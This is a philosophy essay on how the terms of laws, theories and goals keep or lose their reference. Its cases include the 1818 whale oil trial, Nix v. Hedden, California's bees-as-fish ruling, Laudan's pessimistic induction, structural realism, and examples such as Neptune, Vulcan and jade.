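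Mitchill was wrong about who still disagreed. Cow Hampshire's *1819 New Hampshire* (2007) reprints a New-Hampshire Gazette report from a month after the trial, which said that most of the learned opinions had gone against the whale being a fish. The report said this took learning to a dangerous length, and that a man of common sense would go on believing a whale was a fish because it was not a beast or a bird. This argument works only if every animal belongs to one of three groups and "fish" is the group for whatever lives in the water. By the same reasoning an oyster is a fish, and many people had called it one.

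The jurors took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. They may have thought that whales are fish, or only that people who traded in whale oil called it fish oil. The second belief would have been enough for that verdict. Someone can sell oysters as shellfish without having an opinion on whether oysters are fish.

Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, the judge, waited because he knew the legislature was considering a new fish oil bill. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. Riker took this as an implicit sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused Judd's request. This was weak evidence, because legislators who thought the jury had been wrong to apply the old law to whale oil would also have had a reason to narrow the wording. Maurice, who had won, resigned because the new law left his post with too little value or importance.

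### Whether the jurors made a mistake

Many philosophers would say that Mitchill was right and the jury wrong about whales, because biologists had discovered that whales are mammals, not fish. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, calls this the received view. It fits the causal theory of reference, which implies that if whales are of a different kind from the samples of fish, they were never fish, whatever people called them.

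LaPorte accepts a form of the causal theory but rejects this conclusion. He thinks "whales are fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, neither clearly true nor clearly false. Biologists learned a great deal about whales by investigating them, but they made "whales are not fish" true by stipulating a more precise meaning for "fish".

LaPorte does not think all biological names are vague in this way. In 1905 Henry Fairfield Osborn introduced the name "Tyrannosaurus rex" for the species to which a particular fossil belonged. The fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, but Osborn's wording specified that he was naming the species. This is LaPorte's answer to the qua problem, and it works well for names that biologists introduce deliberately. But no one introduced "fish" by stating what sort of kind it named. Herring and cod are both vertebrates with gills, and they are also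 both animals that live in water. A speaker who had learned the word from such examples had no reason to choose between those kinds until someone asked about whales.

Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, also denies that scientists discovered that whales are not fish, but for a different reason. He doubts that there is any scientific category of fish. Dictionaries give a "scientific" definition of fish as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. But some tuna stay up to 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and one lungfish species gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. The definition is meant to cover sharks, bony fish such as salmon, and jawless animals such as lampreys. Biologists have little reason to group just these three together, since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey.

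Defining fish by ancestry would have been hard to propose forty years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and it does not exclude whales either. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes an argument that Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made on Twitter in 2021. If we find the most recent common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish, and count all its descendants as fish, then frogs, birds, humans and dolphins are all fish. Soares thought this was absurd and preferred to define fish by the visible features that matter to people, which he thought made dolphins fish too. Mitchill's comparison of a whale to a man still holds under the definition by ancestry, since both would be fish.

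Dupré concludes that the meaning of "fish" changed. Whales were fish when people called them fish, and they no longer are, because almost all educated people now refuse to call them that. He had once argued that whales were still fish, but he came to doubt that such settled usage could be mistaken. He still thinks that people changed their usage for a bad reason. They learned that whales are mammals and inferred that whales could not be fish, but teachers could just as well have told children that whales are mammalian fish.

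If "fish oil" in the statute meant oil from fish, these views differ on whether the jury was right. On the received view, it was wrong. Dupré's view implies that it was right, provided that New Yorkers in general still counted whales as fish. On LaPorte's view, the meaning of the words had left the question open, and the jurors settled it by a decision, as the imagined travellers to the planet of heavy water did.

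LaPorte's view seems to fit the trial best. Dupré's gives a clear answer when nearly everyone agrees about how to use a word, as people do now about "fish", but in 1818 they did not agree. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has to be settled by decision, since people also disagree about plain facts. But a juror could have accepted everything Mitchill knew about the anatomy of whales and still called them fish without contradicting himself.

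The public does not always follow when scientists revise a classification. A review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts other terms with "jade", which experts decided covers two natural kinds, though nobody has encouraged the public to stop using the one word for both. The reviewer also leaves open whether people will end up calling birds a kind of dinosaur. Even a legislator in 1818 who knew all of later zoology could not have worked out from it what New Yorkers would mean by "fish" in 1918.

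### A fruit that was a vegetable

Judges sometimes accept what scientists tell them but still go by ordinary usage. Under the Tariff Act of 1883, importers paid duty on vegetables but not on fruit. According to Petersen's summary of *Nix v. Hedden*, Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York in 1886, paid the duty, and sued Hedden, the collector of the port, to get it back. Botanists count a tomato as a fruit because it holds the plant's seeds.

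The US Supreme Court decided the case, *Nix v. Hedden*, in 1893. The only witnesses at the trial had testified that neither "fruit" nor "vegetable" had a special meaning in trade, so the judges could not appeal to merchants' usage as Maurice's lawyers had. They did not dispute that tomatoes are botanically fruits, but held that they were vegetables in ordinary speech because people served them with dinner and not as dessert. Nix therefore lost his claim for a refund.

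The court asked whether tomatoes, "considered as provisions", were vegetables or fruit. With that phrase, it addressed the qua problem directly. Tomatoes are both plant organs and food, and the court specified that it was classifying them as food. It had good reason to, since the tariff was on imported food. A tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, much as Dupré's whale could have been both a mammal and a fish, but the customs officer had to classify the tomato as one or the other.

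### Bumble bees in California

Legislators can avoid relying on ordinary or scientific usage by writing a definition. The California Endangered Species Act allows the state's Fish and Game Commission to protect birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not list insects. In 2018 conservation groups asked the Commission to protect four species of bumble bee, and in 2019 it made the bees candidates for listing, according to Stanford Law School's *Native Bumblebees Become First Insects Protected Under the California Endangered Species Act* (2022). The school's law clinic represented the groups. Growers of almonds, citrus and cotton, among others, sued the Commission and won. The growers' lawyers at Nossaman welcomed the ruling in *Fish and Game Commission Violated Law by Seeking to Protect Bees* (2020) as consistent with decades of authority that the Act does not cover insects.

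In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's ruling. The state's Fish and Game Code defines a fish as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part or egg of one of these. A bee is an invertebrate, so it fits this definition. The judges acknowledged that people ordinarily think of fish as living in water, but held that "fish" in the code was a term of art, a word with its own technical meaning. Headline writers joked about the decision. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *'Bees Are Fish' Criticism Mostly Misguided, Law Scholars Say* reported law professors' view that it was less unusual than it sounded.

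The definition applies only where the context does not require something else, so it left some questions open. Pardo, writing on the blog of the law firm Duane Morris, says the judges found one difficulty in the Act's separate listing of amphibians, which is unnecessary if "fish" already includes them. It was also unclear whether "invertebrate" meant any invertebrate or only those that live in water. When legislators added the word in 1969, state officials explained that it would help them control the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms, and nobody mentioned insects.

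In 1980 the Commission tried to list three butterflies under an earlier version of the Act, but another state office stopped it, arguing that insects are not fish. The Commission did list the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land. A snail is not a bird, mammal, amphibian or reptile, so the Commission could protect it only as a fish. When legislators replaced the earlier law in 1984, they carried over every species already on the list, including the snail, and so accepted that at least one land animal counted as a fish under the law.

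The 1984 bill originally named invertebrates, but senators took the word out. A Senate committee then wrote that the bill "would exclude all invertebrates", but the state's wildlife department called the deletion a minor change. The department had earlier argued that naming invertebrates would only remove doubts about a power the Commission already had. The judges held that they had to interpret the Act liberally, and thought the history as a whole supported a broad reading. They concluded that the Commission may list any invertebrate, and the state's supreme court declined to review the case.

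The snail is good evidence that "fish" in the Act was not limited to animals that live in water. It is weaker evidence that legislators in 1984 wanted to protect insects, and the deleted word suggests that some of them did not.

### Asking what the law was for

When these sources conflict, a judge can also consider the law's purpose. In the New York case this would have favoured Maurice, since contaminated whale oil could harm a buyer whether or not whales are fish. It helps less in the California case, where there were two purposes to consider. Legislators broadened the definition of fish to control what people harvest, and nobody harvests bumble bees. But they passed the Act to keep species from dying out, and bumble bee species can die out too. The Act's purpose was more relevant because the judges were interpreting the Act.

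A judge who prefers ordinary usage has to decide whose usage to follow, and from what time. If New York's old law were still in force, a judge who followed present usage would find for Judd, while one who followed the usage of 1818 might not. Lewis had the same problem with the terms of a theory that scientists later amend. Judges who defer to scientists have a different problem when no scientific category matches the word, as Dupré argues is the case with "fish". A legal definition avoids both problems only until someone disputes a word in it. California's definition of "fish" includes "a wild fish", which wouldn't have helped Judd's jury decide whether a whale is a fish.

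Courts can manage with imperfect words partly because they can find out why legislators chose them. The California judges had letters, committee reports and successive drafts going back to 1969. Legislators can also amend the law when they dislike the result, as New York's did within months by changing which oils needed inspection. But when California's legislators revised the definition of fish in 2015, long after the dispute about the butterflies, they changed only its style.

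A goal built into a machine has no record of what its words were meant to cover, such as a law's committee reports, and no way to be amended, unless its designer provides them. The owner of the iron warehouse, who asked in 1770 for as much phlogiston as possible, left no such record and was not there to amend the instruction.

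## How often the terms of successful theories survive

The owner of the iron warehouse was unlucky to choose the word "phlogiston", which in 1770 belonged to the best chemistry available. It is hard to say how unlucky he was, and anyone who states a goal in the terms of a current theory might want to know how often such terms last. Famous cases can't settle this, because philosophers chose them for being instructive rather than typical. The best-known figure comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), although he was not mainly trying to estimate how often terms last.

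### Laudan's argument

Laudan was arguing against scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least approximately true and that their central terms name real things. Their main reason is the no-miracles argument. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, mention that physicists can predict a magnetic property of the electron to better than one part in a billion. Realists say this would be a miracle if the theory had nothing to do with what the world is like. Laudan replied that history contains too many such miracles. His argument runs roughly as follows:

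1. If success is good evidence that a theory's central terms refer, then most successful theories of the past had central terms that referred.
2. Most successful theories of the past had central terms that, judging by present science, referred to nothing.
3. A theory whose central terms refer to nothing is not even approximately true.
4. So success is not good evidence that a theory's central terms refer, or that the theory is approximately true.

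He supported the second premise with a list of twelve theories, including those of phlogiston, caloric and vital forces. The others are the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the theory of bodily humours, an early theory of static electricity, a geological theory that relied on Noah's flood, a theory of heat as vibration, circular inertia, spontaneous generation, and two theories of the ether, a medium that physicists thought filled space and carried light or electromagnetic effects.

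The ethers are his best examples, because nobody can dismiss nineteenth-century optics as immature science. Fresnel's ether theory implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, and experimenters found one. Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Meanwhile atomic theory, whose central term still refers, was having little success. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move also took about thirty years to persuade geologists, who then accepted a modified version.

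A few failures would not establish the second premise, since good evidence sometimes misleads. Laudan therefore suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we now think referred, one could find "half a dozen" whose terms we think substantially did not.

### One in seven

If Laudan's ratio were a base rate, the central terms of a successful theory would have a one in seven chance of surviving. A goal that depended on two such theories would have about a one in 49 chance of keeping its terms, if the survival of one theory's terms were independent of the other's.

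However, Laudan introduced the ratio with the words "I daresay", and he admitted that a proper test would take more historical research than he could do in that paper. It also isn't clear how researchers would count theories. His list has two ethers, and he mentions a gravitational ether and a physiological one outside it, so "ether" could count as one failure or four. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been, given that it varied from person to person and changed over time.

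Terms can also survive when their theories are abandoned, so the survival rate of theories doesn't tell us the survival rate of terms. Before the 1960s, most geologists denied that continents move sideways. Laudan classes their theories as successful and apparently referring, but badly wrong. The word "continent" survived when those theories were abandoned, as "temperature" survived the loss of caloric. Someone who counted all the words in the theories on Laudan's list, rather than just the central posits, would find many more survivors.

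The count also depends on the theory of reference. Very few terms fail to refer under a simple causal theory, while a strict descriptive theory leaves very few that do refer. Laudan used Putnam's principle of charity without endorsing it.

### False positives

Peter Lewis (2001) argues in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* that even an accurate ratio would not support Laudan's conclusion. He thinks that arguments like Laudan's, usually called "pessimistic inductions", involve a mistake about statistics. (Peter Lewis is not David Lewis, who wrote about theoretical terms.)

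Magnus and Callender explain the mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy, with a medical test. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, that the test always detects it, and that 5 per cent of healthy people also test positive. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will be ill. People tend to assume that anyone who tests positive is probably ill, because they forget how rare the disease is.

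Suppose success is used as a test for truth, and scientists in some earlier century had 10 true theories and 600 false ones. All the true theories succeeded, and so did 10 per cent of the false ones, or 60. False theories then outnumbered true ones among the successes by six to one, as Laudan supposed, even though 90 per cent of false theories failed the test. If scientists in a later century have 300 true theories and 300 false ones, then 300 true theories and 30 false ones pass the same test, so about 91 per cent of the successful theories are true. Laudan's examples may therefore show only that true theories used to be scarce.

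Magnus and Callender point out that the no-miracles argument has the same gap. Realists can't infer that a theory is probably true from its success without assuming something about how many current theories are true. If they have independent evidence for that assumption, they don't need the argument. Without it, they are assuming what their critics deny. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that this objection treats a theory as if it were drawn at random from a population, which the realist's argument does not do.

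Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that anyone can define the pool of false and unsuccessful theories that Peter Lewis needs. The pool might include every idea in a scientific journal, or only the proposals of eminent scientists. This is a serious problem because a realist could make success look as reliable a sign of truth as he liked by adding worthless theories to the pool.

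Someone whose goal uses a term from a successful theory cares less about how reliable the test is than about what proportion of successful theories keep their terms. Similarly, a patient who has tested positive wants to know how likely she is to be ill, and she can't work that out from the test's error rate alone. In the imaginary earlier century, one in seven successful theories kept its terms, although the test was fairly good. Peter Lewis's point would reassure the person with the goal only if true theories are more common now than they were then.

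Saatsi also discusses an objection by Marc Lange, and illustrates it with a company whose ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years. All the changes could have been to the same seat. If so, and if no one served twice, 240 of the 250 people who have been directors have left, or 96 per cent, yet nine of the ten current directors have served for the whole period. Similarly, a few unsettled fields could account for most of the abandoned theories while terms in other fields survived.

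Saatsi replies that Laudan wanted to break the link between success and truth, not to make a forecast. His examples could do that even if scientists never abandoned another theory. This seems right about Laudan, but someone with a goal needs a forecast. She would do better to pick a date in the past, count how many of the theories then accepted in her field have since failed, and repeat this for other dates.

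### Larger samples and later theories

Laudan chose his twelve theories to make a point, so his list has too many failures to be a fair sample. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses pessimists of picking the cases that suit them. In 2013 he sampled theories from four sources, among them the Oxford Dictionary of Biology, and found that most had not been refuted. But three of the four sources were not mainly historical. The editors of a dictionary for working biologists have little reason to include a theory that nobody holds any more, so his sample probably has too many survivors.

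In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016), Mizrahi searched the text of JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and of Springer's publications, and reported further evidence against the picture of science as a graveyard. Results from such searches need careful interpretation because historians still write about abandoned terms such as phlogiston and the ether.

Ludwig Fahrbach objects that the pessimists' examples are too old. He argues that the quantity and quality of scientific evidence have recently increased enormously, so the best current theories are far more successful than any refuted theory. Suppose the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years. About 97 per cent of it would then date from the last hundred years, and the theories on Laudan's list, which all flourished earlier, would come from the other 3 per cent.

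A pessimist can answer that chemists in 1770 also had far more evidence than their predecessors, and still believed in phlogiston. It is also unclear whether we should measure the history of science by the amount of work done, since a thousand experiments that take the same theory for granted may test it no harder than ten. But Fahrbach has given a good reason to think that a term's chances of survival are better than one in seven if it has already survived a century of increasingly precise experiments.

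### Theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford argues that the main danger is that scientists have not thought of the right theory, and that more evidence does not remove this danger. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered. He thinks they have repeatedly missed alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day equally well and that later scientists accepted. Driesch's argument for entelechy went wrong in this way.

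Mizrahi thinks that Stanford, too, hand-picks his cases, and that they do not clearly support pessimism, since in each of them someone did eventually think of the alternative. But this does little to help a person whose goal used the older theory's terms.

Fahrbach's argument is only a partial answer to Stanford's. With many more scientists, one of them is more likely to think of a missing alternative, but people who learned from the same textbooks may all miss the same one. Stanford's argument also can't be used to calculate a survival rate, because nobody can count the theories that no one has thought of yet.

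### What became of the ether

Some realists accept that many successful theories were badly wrong, but argue that the parts responsible for their success survived. Psillos defends this view, and the ether is one of his main examples. As Rivat explains, Psillos holds that a theoretical term names whatever has the properties the theory needed to explain the phenomena. Maxwell's ether was a continuous medium that carried light waves at a finite speed and held their energy on the way. The electromagnetic field does the same, so Psillos says that "luminiferous ether" referred to the field.

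The philosopher Steven French objects that Maxwell's ether was also mechanical and made of molecules, and the field is neither. Rivat agrees, and adds that without those properties, the description fits too many things. It might fit a space-time containing photons and other particles as well as it fits the field.

It is also hard to know in advance which properties a theory can do without. A physicist in 1870 trying to identify which parts of ether theory were responsible for its success would probably have included the ether's mechanical nature. Physicists sometimes learn only from a later theory that their predictions did not require an assumption that had seemed indispensable. Psillos's account may therefore explain why a past theory succeeded without helping anyone predict which current terms will last.

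Galileo used the everyday word "heaviness" for whatever makes things fall near the ground, and he took it to be an internal quality of those things. Newton's gravitational force is a relation between bodies, and Rivat concludes that on Psillos's account Galileo's "heaviness" did not refer to it. This result seems strange, since on the same account "ether" did refer to something physicists still accept.

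### Keeping the equations

Structural realists defend a theory's account of the relations between things, but not its account of the things themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the idea to Paris in the 1890s, when critics were saying that science was bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. Henri Poincaré answered in 1900 that the equations often survive, and that they express real relations between things whose nature we can't know. John Worrall revived this view in 1989.

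Their favourite example is Fresnel's account of reflection. Suppose that light meets a sheet of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, the size of the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

If i is 60 degrees, r is about 35 degrees in ordinary glass, and the fraction is about 0.42. Energy depends on the square of this fraction, so the glass reflects about 18 per cent of the light. Fresnel thought the vibration was a movement of the ether. According to electromagnetic theory it is a change in an electric field, but the equation is the same and gives the same 18 per cent.

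Few cases are as simple as this one, and even here Schaffner found that Fresnel's laws needed some correction. Laudan adds that many claims about the ether can't reappear in relativity even as approximations. Physicists once had theories about the ether's density, for example, but nothing in relativity corresponds to that quantity. Ludwig Boltzmann, a contemporary of Poincaré's, thought that if the history of science is a reason to distrust unobservable things, it is also a reason to distrust equations. He was defending the existence of atoms, which most physicists accepted a few years later.

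In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we learn from a theory is that there are three hidden things, and that some relation holds between the first and the second, and between the second and the third, but not between any others. A teapot, the Moon and a left shoe would satisfy this theory. Logicians count any list of pairs as a relation, so we can define one that holds only between the teapot and the Moon, and between the Moon and the shoe. We could do the same with any other three objects, so the theory requires only that at least three things exist.

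The same trick works for much more complicated structures, including the Ramsey sentence of a whole theory. If the only words left in that sentence refer to things we can observe, it is true as long as the theory's observable predictions are right and the world contains enough things. A structural realist who claims to know only this knows hardly more than someone who trusts the predictions and has no opinion about the rest.

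Structural realists can reply that they mean real relations, such as one event's causing another or one quantity's varying with another, and not just any list of pairs. In Fresnel's case, the vibrations on both sides of the equation affect how bright the light is, which anyone can measure, so arbitrary objects couldn't take their place. This is a good reply, but it makes structural realism look more like Psillos's view. Calling a relation causal describes what kind of relation it is as well as its pattern, so structural realists now claim to know something about the nature of things.

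### From posits to everyday goals

Even an accurate version of Laudan's ratio would cover only the posits of scientific theories, and people state most of their goals in folk terms. Believers in the theories on his list also used folk terms for things we still believe in. Astronomers who believed in crystalline spheres wrote about planets, and physicians who believed in humours wrote about fevers. Folk terms aren't always safe, though, since "demon" was an everyday word too. To estimate how often they survive, someone could draw nouns at random from a dictionary of 1700 and find out what became of each. The dictionary's editors could not have known which terms later scientists would keep, so this would avoid the bias in Mizrahi's sample.

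Evidence about a particular term in a current theory should count for more than the rate at which terms survive in general. Magnus and Callender recommend such "retail" arguments over "wholesale" arguments about science as a whole. Physicists came to accept atoms because of evidence such as Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, without needing to know how often theories in general had turned out to be true.

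The two realist defenses also help some goals more than others. Suppose a telescope maker in 1850 told his workshop to lose as little light as possible to reflection, and to keep the ether in each tube at rest. After physicists gave up the ether, his successors could still follow the first instruction, because Fresnel's equation gives the same losses, but they could not follow the second. Psillos would tell them that "ether" had named the electromagnetic field all along, but in relativity it is meaningless to say that the field itself is at rest. So a goal can fail even when its words keep their referents, if it concerns a property that the referent never had.

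A surviving equation may be too little for a goal as well. The same equation describes heat spreading through a wall and ink spreading through still water:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x².

Here u is the temperature or the concentration of ink at distance x and time t, and D is a number that depends on how easily the heat or the ink spreads. Physicists could keep this equation when they gave up caloric. But someone who wants a warm bedroom cares that u is a temperature, because ink spreading through a tank according to the same equation would not warm the room.

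The householder can check with a thermometer, but someone whose goal is for people to suffer less pain may have no such check. Scientists might one day replace their whole account of the mind and still keep every law about what causes pain and what pain makes people do. She would still want to know whether the state these laws now describe hurts.

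## Whether the way a term was introduced predicts its fate

People learned the words "water" and "temperature" from things they could see or feel, and both words survived large changes of theory. Scientists introduced "phlogiston", "caloric" and "entelechy" to name things nobody had observed, which were supposed to explain things people had observed, and all three failed. This suggests a rule for choosing the words of a goal, which is that terms anchored to samples survive, while terms introduced for something postulated are at risk.

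### Why samples might protect a word

A causal theorist would expect a word introduced using samples to survive changes in what people believe about them, because the samples themselves stay the same. For example, people who are wrong about the colour of gold are still talking about gold.

Brigandt summarises a more exact version of the theory by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, which adds foils, things that lack some of the samples' typical properties. For water, these properties might be that it is clear and quenches thirst. The word names everything with the inner constitution that helps cause each of these properties in every sample and that none of the foils has. Speakers don't need to know what this constitution is, so a discovery about it would leave the word without a referent only if it showed that the samples share no such constitution.

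A descriptivist would expect the same result for a different reason. Most people describe water by how it looks and what it does, and new chemistry is unlikely to contradict that description. But the description of a posit comes from a theory, so it often fails when the theory does.

The simple causal theory gives no reason to think posits are at risk, because it lets almost none of them fail. Causal descriptivism does, because it also requires the scientific theory to be roughly right about how the posit works.

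The risk can fall over time. In Hao's account, when Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, the word "quark" was not closely tied to any experimental result, so it referred to something only if his description was exactly true. Experiments at the end of the decade produced results that quarks explained. Physicists could then use the word for whatever had caused those results, and correct the description while still referring to the same thing.

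### Thirteen terms

| Term | How people introduced it | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | For the liquid in rivers and wells | Kept | The samples shared a composition |
| Temperature | For how hot things feel, and later for what thermometers measure | Kept | Physicists found a quantity that does what people thought temperature did |
| Jade | For certain carved stones | Kept, for two kinds of rock | Carvers and buyers still wanted both |
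| Dropsy | For swelling that doctors saw in patients | Dropped by doctors | The swelling had several different causes |
| Witch | For people suspected of harmful magic | Dropped as a name for anyone with such powers | Nobody had them |
| Andrewsite | For mineral specimens, in 1871 | Dropped in 1990 | The specimens were mixtures of other minerals |
| Atom | To explain the weights in which elements combine | Kept | Atoms exist, though physicists can split them |
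| Electron | To explain electrical effects | Kept | Experimenters found particles with the right charge |
| Neptune | To explain the orbit of Uranus | Kept | The planet was there |
| Vulcan | To explain the orbit of Mercury | Dropped | There was no such planet |
| Helium | To explain a line in the Sun's spectrum | Kept | Chemists later found the gas on Earth |
| Coronium | To explain a line in the spectrum of the Sun's outer atmosphere | Dropped | The line came from iron |
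| Phlogiston | To explain burning | Dropped | Burning things do not all release one substance |

Three of the six terms anchored to samples survived, as did four of the seven posits, so anchoring a term to samples does not guarantee that it will last.

However, when a sample-based term failed, what it had been used to describe usually still existed. Doctors stopped using "dropsy" as a diagnosis after learning that a failing heart, liver or kidney could cause the swelling, but patients still had the swelling. A hospital that aimed to relieve dropsy could keep its goal, though it could no longer expect one treatment to work for everyone. In 1785 the physician William Withering reported that foxglove helped many patients with dropsy but not all of them. Foxglove acts on the heart, so it does little for someone whose swelling comes from a diseased liver.

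With "witch", by contrast, the description must have mattered more than the samples. A magistrate could point to many accused women, but none of them had magical powers. If the samples alone had determined what the word named, it would have named some kind that the accused really belonged to, perhaps just human beings, and nobody meant that. A magistrate who wanted to rid his town of witches had no goal left once he learned that there were none, although all the people he had called witches were still there.

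### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving quite as they had calculated. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin and found it on the first night, within a degree of the predicted position.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the known planets could not explain all of this movement. The unexplained part was about 38 arcseconds a century by his figures and 43 by later ones (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the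 Sun, and astronomers began calling the proposed planet Vulcan. They searched for decades, and some thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the movement without another planet. In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds and leaves nothing for Vulcan to explain.

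No one could therefore have told which planet was real from the way the two were proposed. The same man inferred both from the same kind of evidence, using the same theory of gravity. If anything, Vulcan seemed more likely to be real, because by 1859 the method had already worked once.

Le Verrier's description of Neptune was also partly wrong. He calculated that it was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is about 30, and his estimate of its mass was roughly double the true value. His predicted position was good partly because the calculated orbit happened to run close to the real one in those years. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that the planet Galle found was not the one Le Verrier had calculated, and that finding it was a happy accident. On a strict descriptive theory, Peirce was right. But Le Verrier wanted to know what was pulling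 on Uranus, and that was Neptune, so it seems better to say that he was referring to Neptune and was wrong about its orbit.

Kripke used "Neptune" as an example of a name whose reference is fixed by description, supposing that Le Verrier named the planet before anyone had seen it. But astronomers chose the name after Galle's discovery, when they could point to the planet. They also began using "Vulcan" after a supposed sighting, which turned out to be a mistake. The important difference was that other astronomers could look for Neptune on the following nights and find it.

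Helium and coronium are a similar pair. Astronomers introduced each name for an unknown element, because they had seen a line in the Sun's light that matched no element they knew. The chemist William Ramsay found helium on Earth in 1895. In the 1930s physicists traced the supposed coronium line to iron atoms that had lost many of their electrons.

### Atoms, electrons and borrowed names

Chemists could keep atoms after physicists had split them, because Dalton's explanation of combining weights required only that atoms stay whole in chemical reactions.

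The electron survived as a concept even though its early description was less accurate than today's. In 1897 J. J. Thomson studied cathode rays, the streams that cross a nearly airless glass tube when a high voltage is applied. According to Hao, he described the particles in them as negatively charged, with a ratio of mass to charge about 1,400 times smaller than that of a hydrogen atom. The modern figure is about 1,840, but Thomson's was close enough to distinguish these particles from anything else then known. He called them "corpuscles", and physicists later settled on "electrons", a word already in use for a unit of charge. Other physicists had named particles emitted by some radioactive materials "beta particles" before learning that they were also electrons.

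A posit can also survive while losing its name. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle to explain some features of radioactive decay, and called it the neutron. Two years later James Chadwick used the same word for a much heavier particle he had discovered. Physicists now call Pauli's particle the neutrino. If someone had later read a 1931 instruction to look for Pauli's neutrons and gone by the word "neutron" alone, they would have looked for the wrong particle.

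### Two kinds of jade

Putnam used "jade" as an example of a word that applies to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and said the Chinese did not recognise a difference between them. LaPorte disputes this. In his account, the Chinese had worked with nephrite for thousands of years when they encountered jadeite. They saw at once that it was a different stone, but after some debate decided to call it jade too. If LaPorte is right, this was a real version of Twin Earth in which people extended the old word to the new substance, which Putnam thought they should not do.

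*Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a history of the names for jade, presents evidence against both accounts. The Chinese word usually translated as "jade", *yù*, also covers carving stones such as agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli. When bright green stone from Burma became a regular import in the late eighteenth century, the Chinese had a separate name for it, *fei cui*. Putnam was therefore wrong that they saw no difference. LaPorte's claim that they had used the old word for only one mineral also looks doubtful. Neil Levy, reviewing LaPorte's book, had already objected that if the Chinese marked the difference, calling both stones "jade" might mean no more than calling koalas "bears".

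Liu and colleagues want the gem trade to replace "jadeite" with "fei cui", so they are not neutral about these names. But their evidence that *yù* is a broad term does not obviously support that change, so it seems more reliable.

The European names come from Spaniards in the Americas, who thought that a green stone they found there could treat kidney disease. They called it *piedra de la yjada*, or loin stone, which is where "jade" comes from. Translators put this into Latin as *lapis nephriticus*, the source of "nephrite". In the 1840s the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed a white jade thought to come from China. He assumed it was the same as the American stone and called it nephrite. In 1863 he found that green jade looted from the Summer Palace near Beijing had a different composition, and named it jadeite. The American stone later proved to be jadeite.

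The first samples called "nephrite" were of the American stone, but mineralogists now use the word for the white stone that Damour mistook for the American one. Samples can keep a word's reference steady only as long as people go on using the word for them.

Liu and colleagues explain that both types of jade are rocks, so it is also not quite right to say that jade turned out to be two minerals. Nephrite consists mainly of tremolite or actinolite, while the other type can contain jadeite and two related minerals, omphacite and kosmochlor, in varying proportions. Some pieces once thought to be pure jadeite are mixtures, and in others omphacite is the main mineral. Gem dealers can accept this because they care how a stone looks, how well it polishes and whether it is tough enough to carve. Testing guidelines in China and Hong Kong do not require a detailed analysis of composition.

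LaPorte's comparison of topaz and ruby shows that composition doesn't determine how far people extend a word either. "Topaz" originally applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colours share that structure.

### Other ways to predict survival

One useful test is whether a word names something that needs explaining or someone's explanation of it. Words for explanations are riskier, because things that need explaining do not often turn out to be unreal. "Witch" is one of the risky words, since people blamed witches for sick children and dead cattle. The test also separates "life" from "vital force". But it could not have distinguished Neptune from Vulcan, since both were explanations, and it would have wrongly predicted that doctors would keep "dropsy".

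Another possible predictor is whether one kind underlies the samples. This correctly predicts the fate of "water", "dropsy" and "andrewsite", but not of "jade". It does not apply to a posit that nobody has yet found. It is also right about "witch" for the wrong reason, since there would still have been no witches even if doctors had discovered that all the accused women suffered from the same illness.

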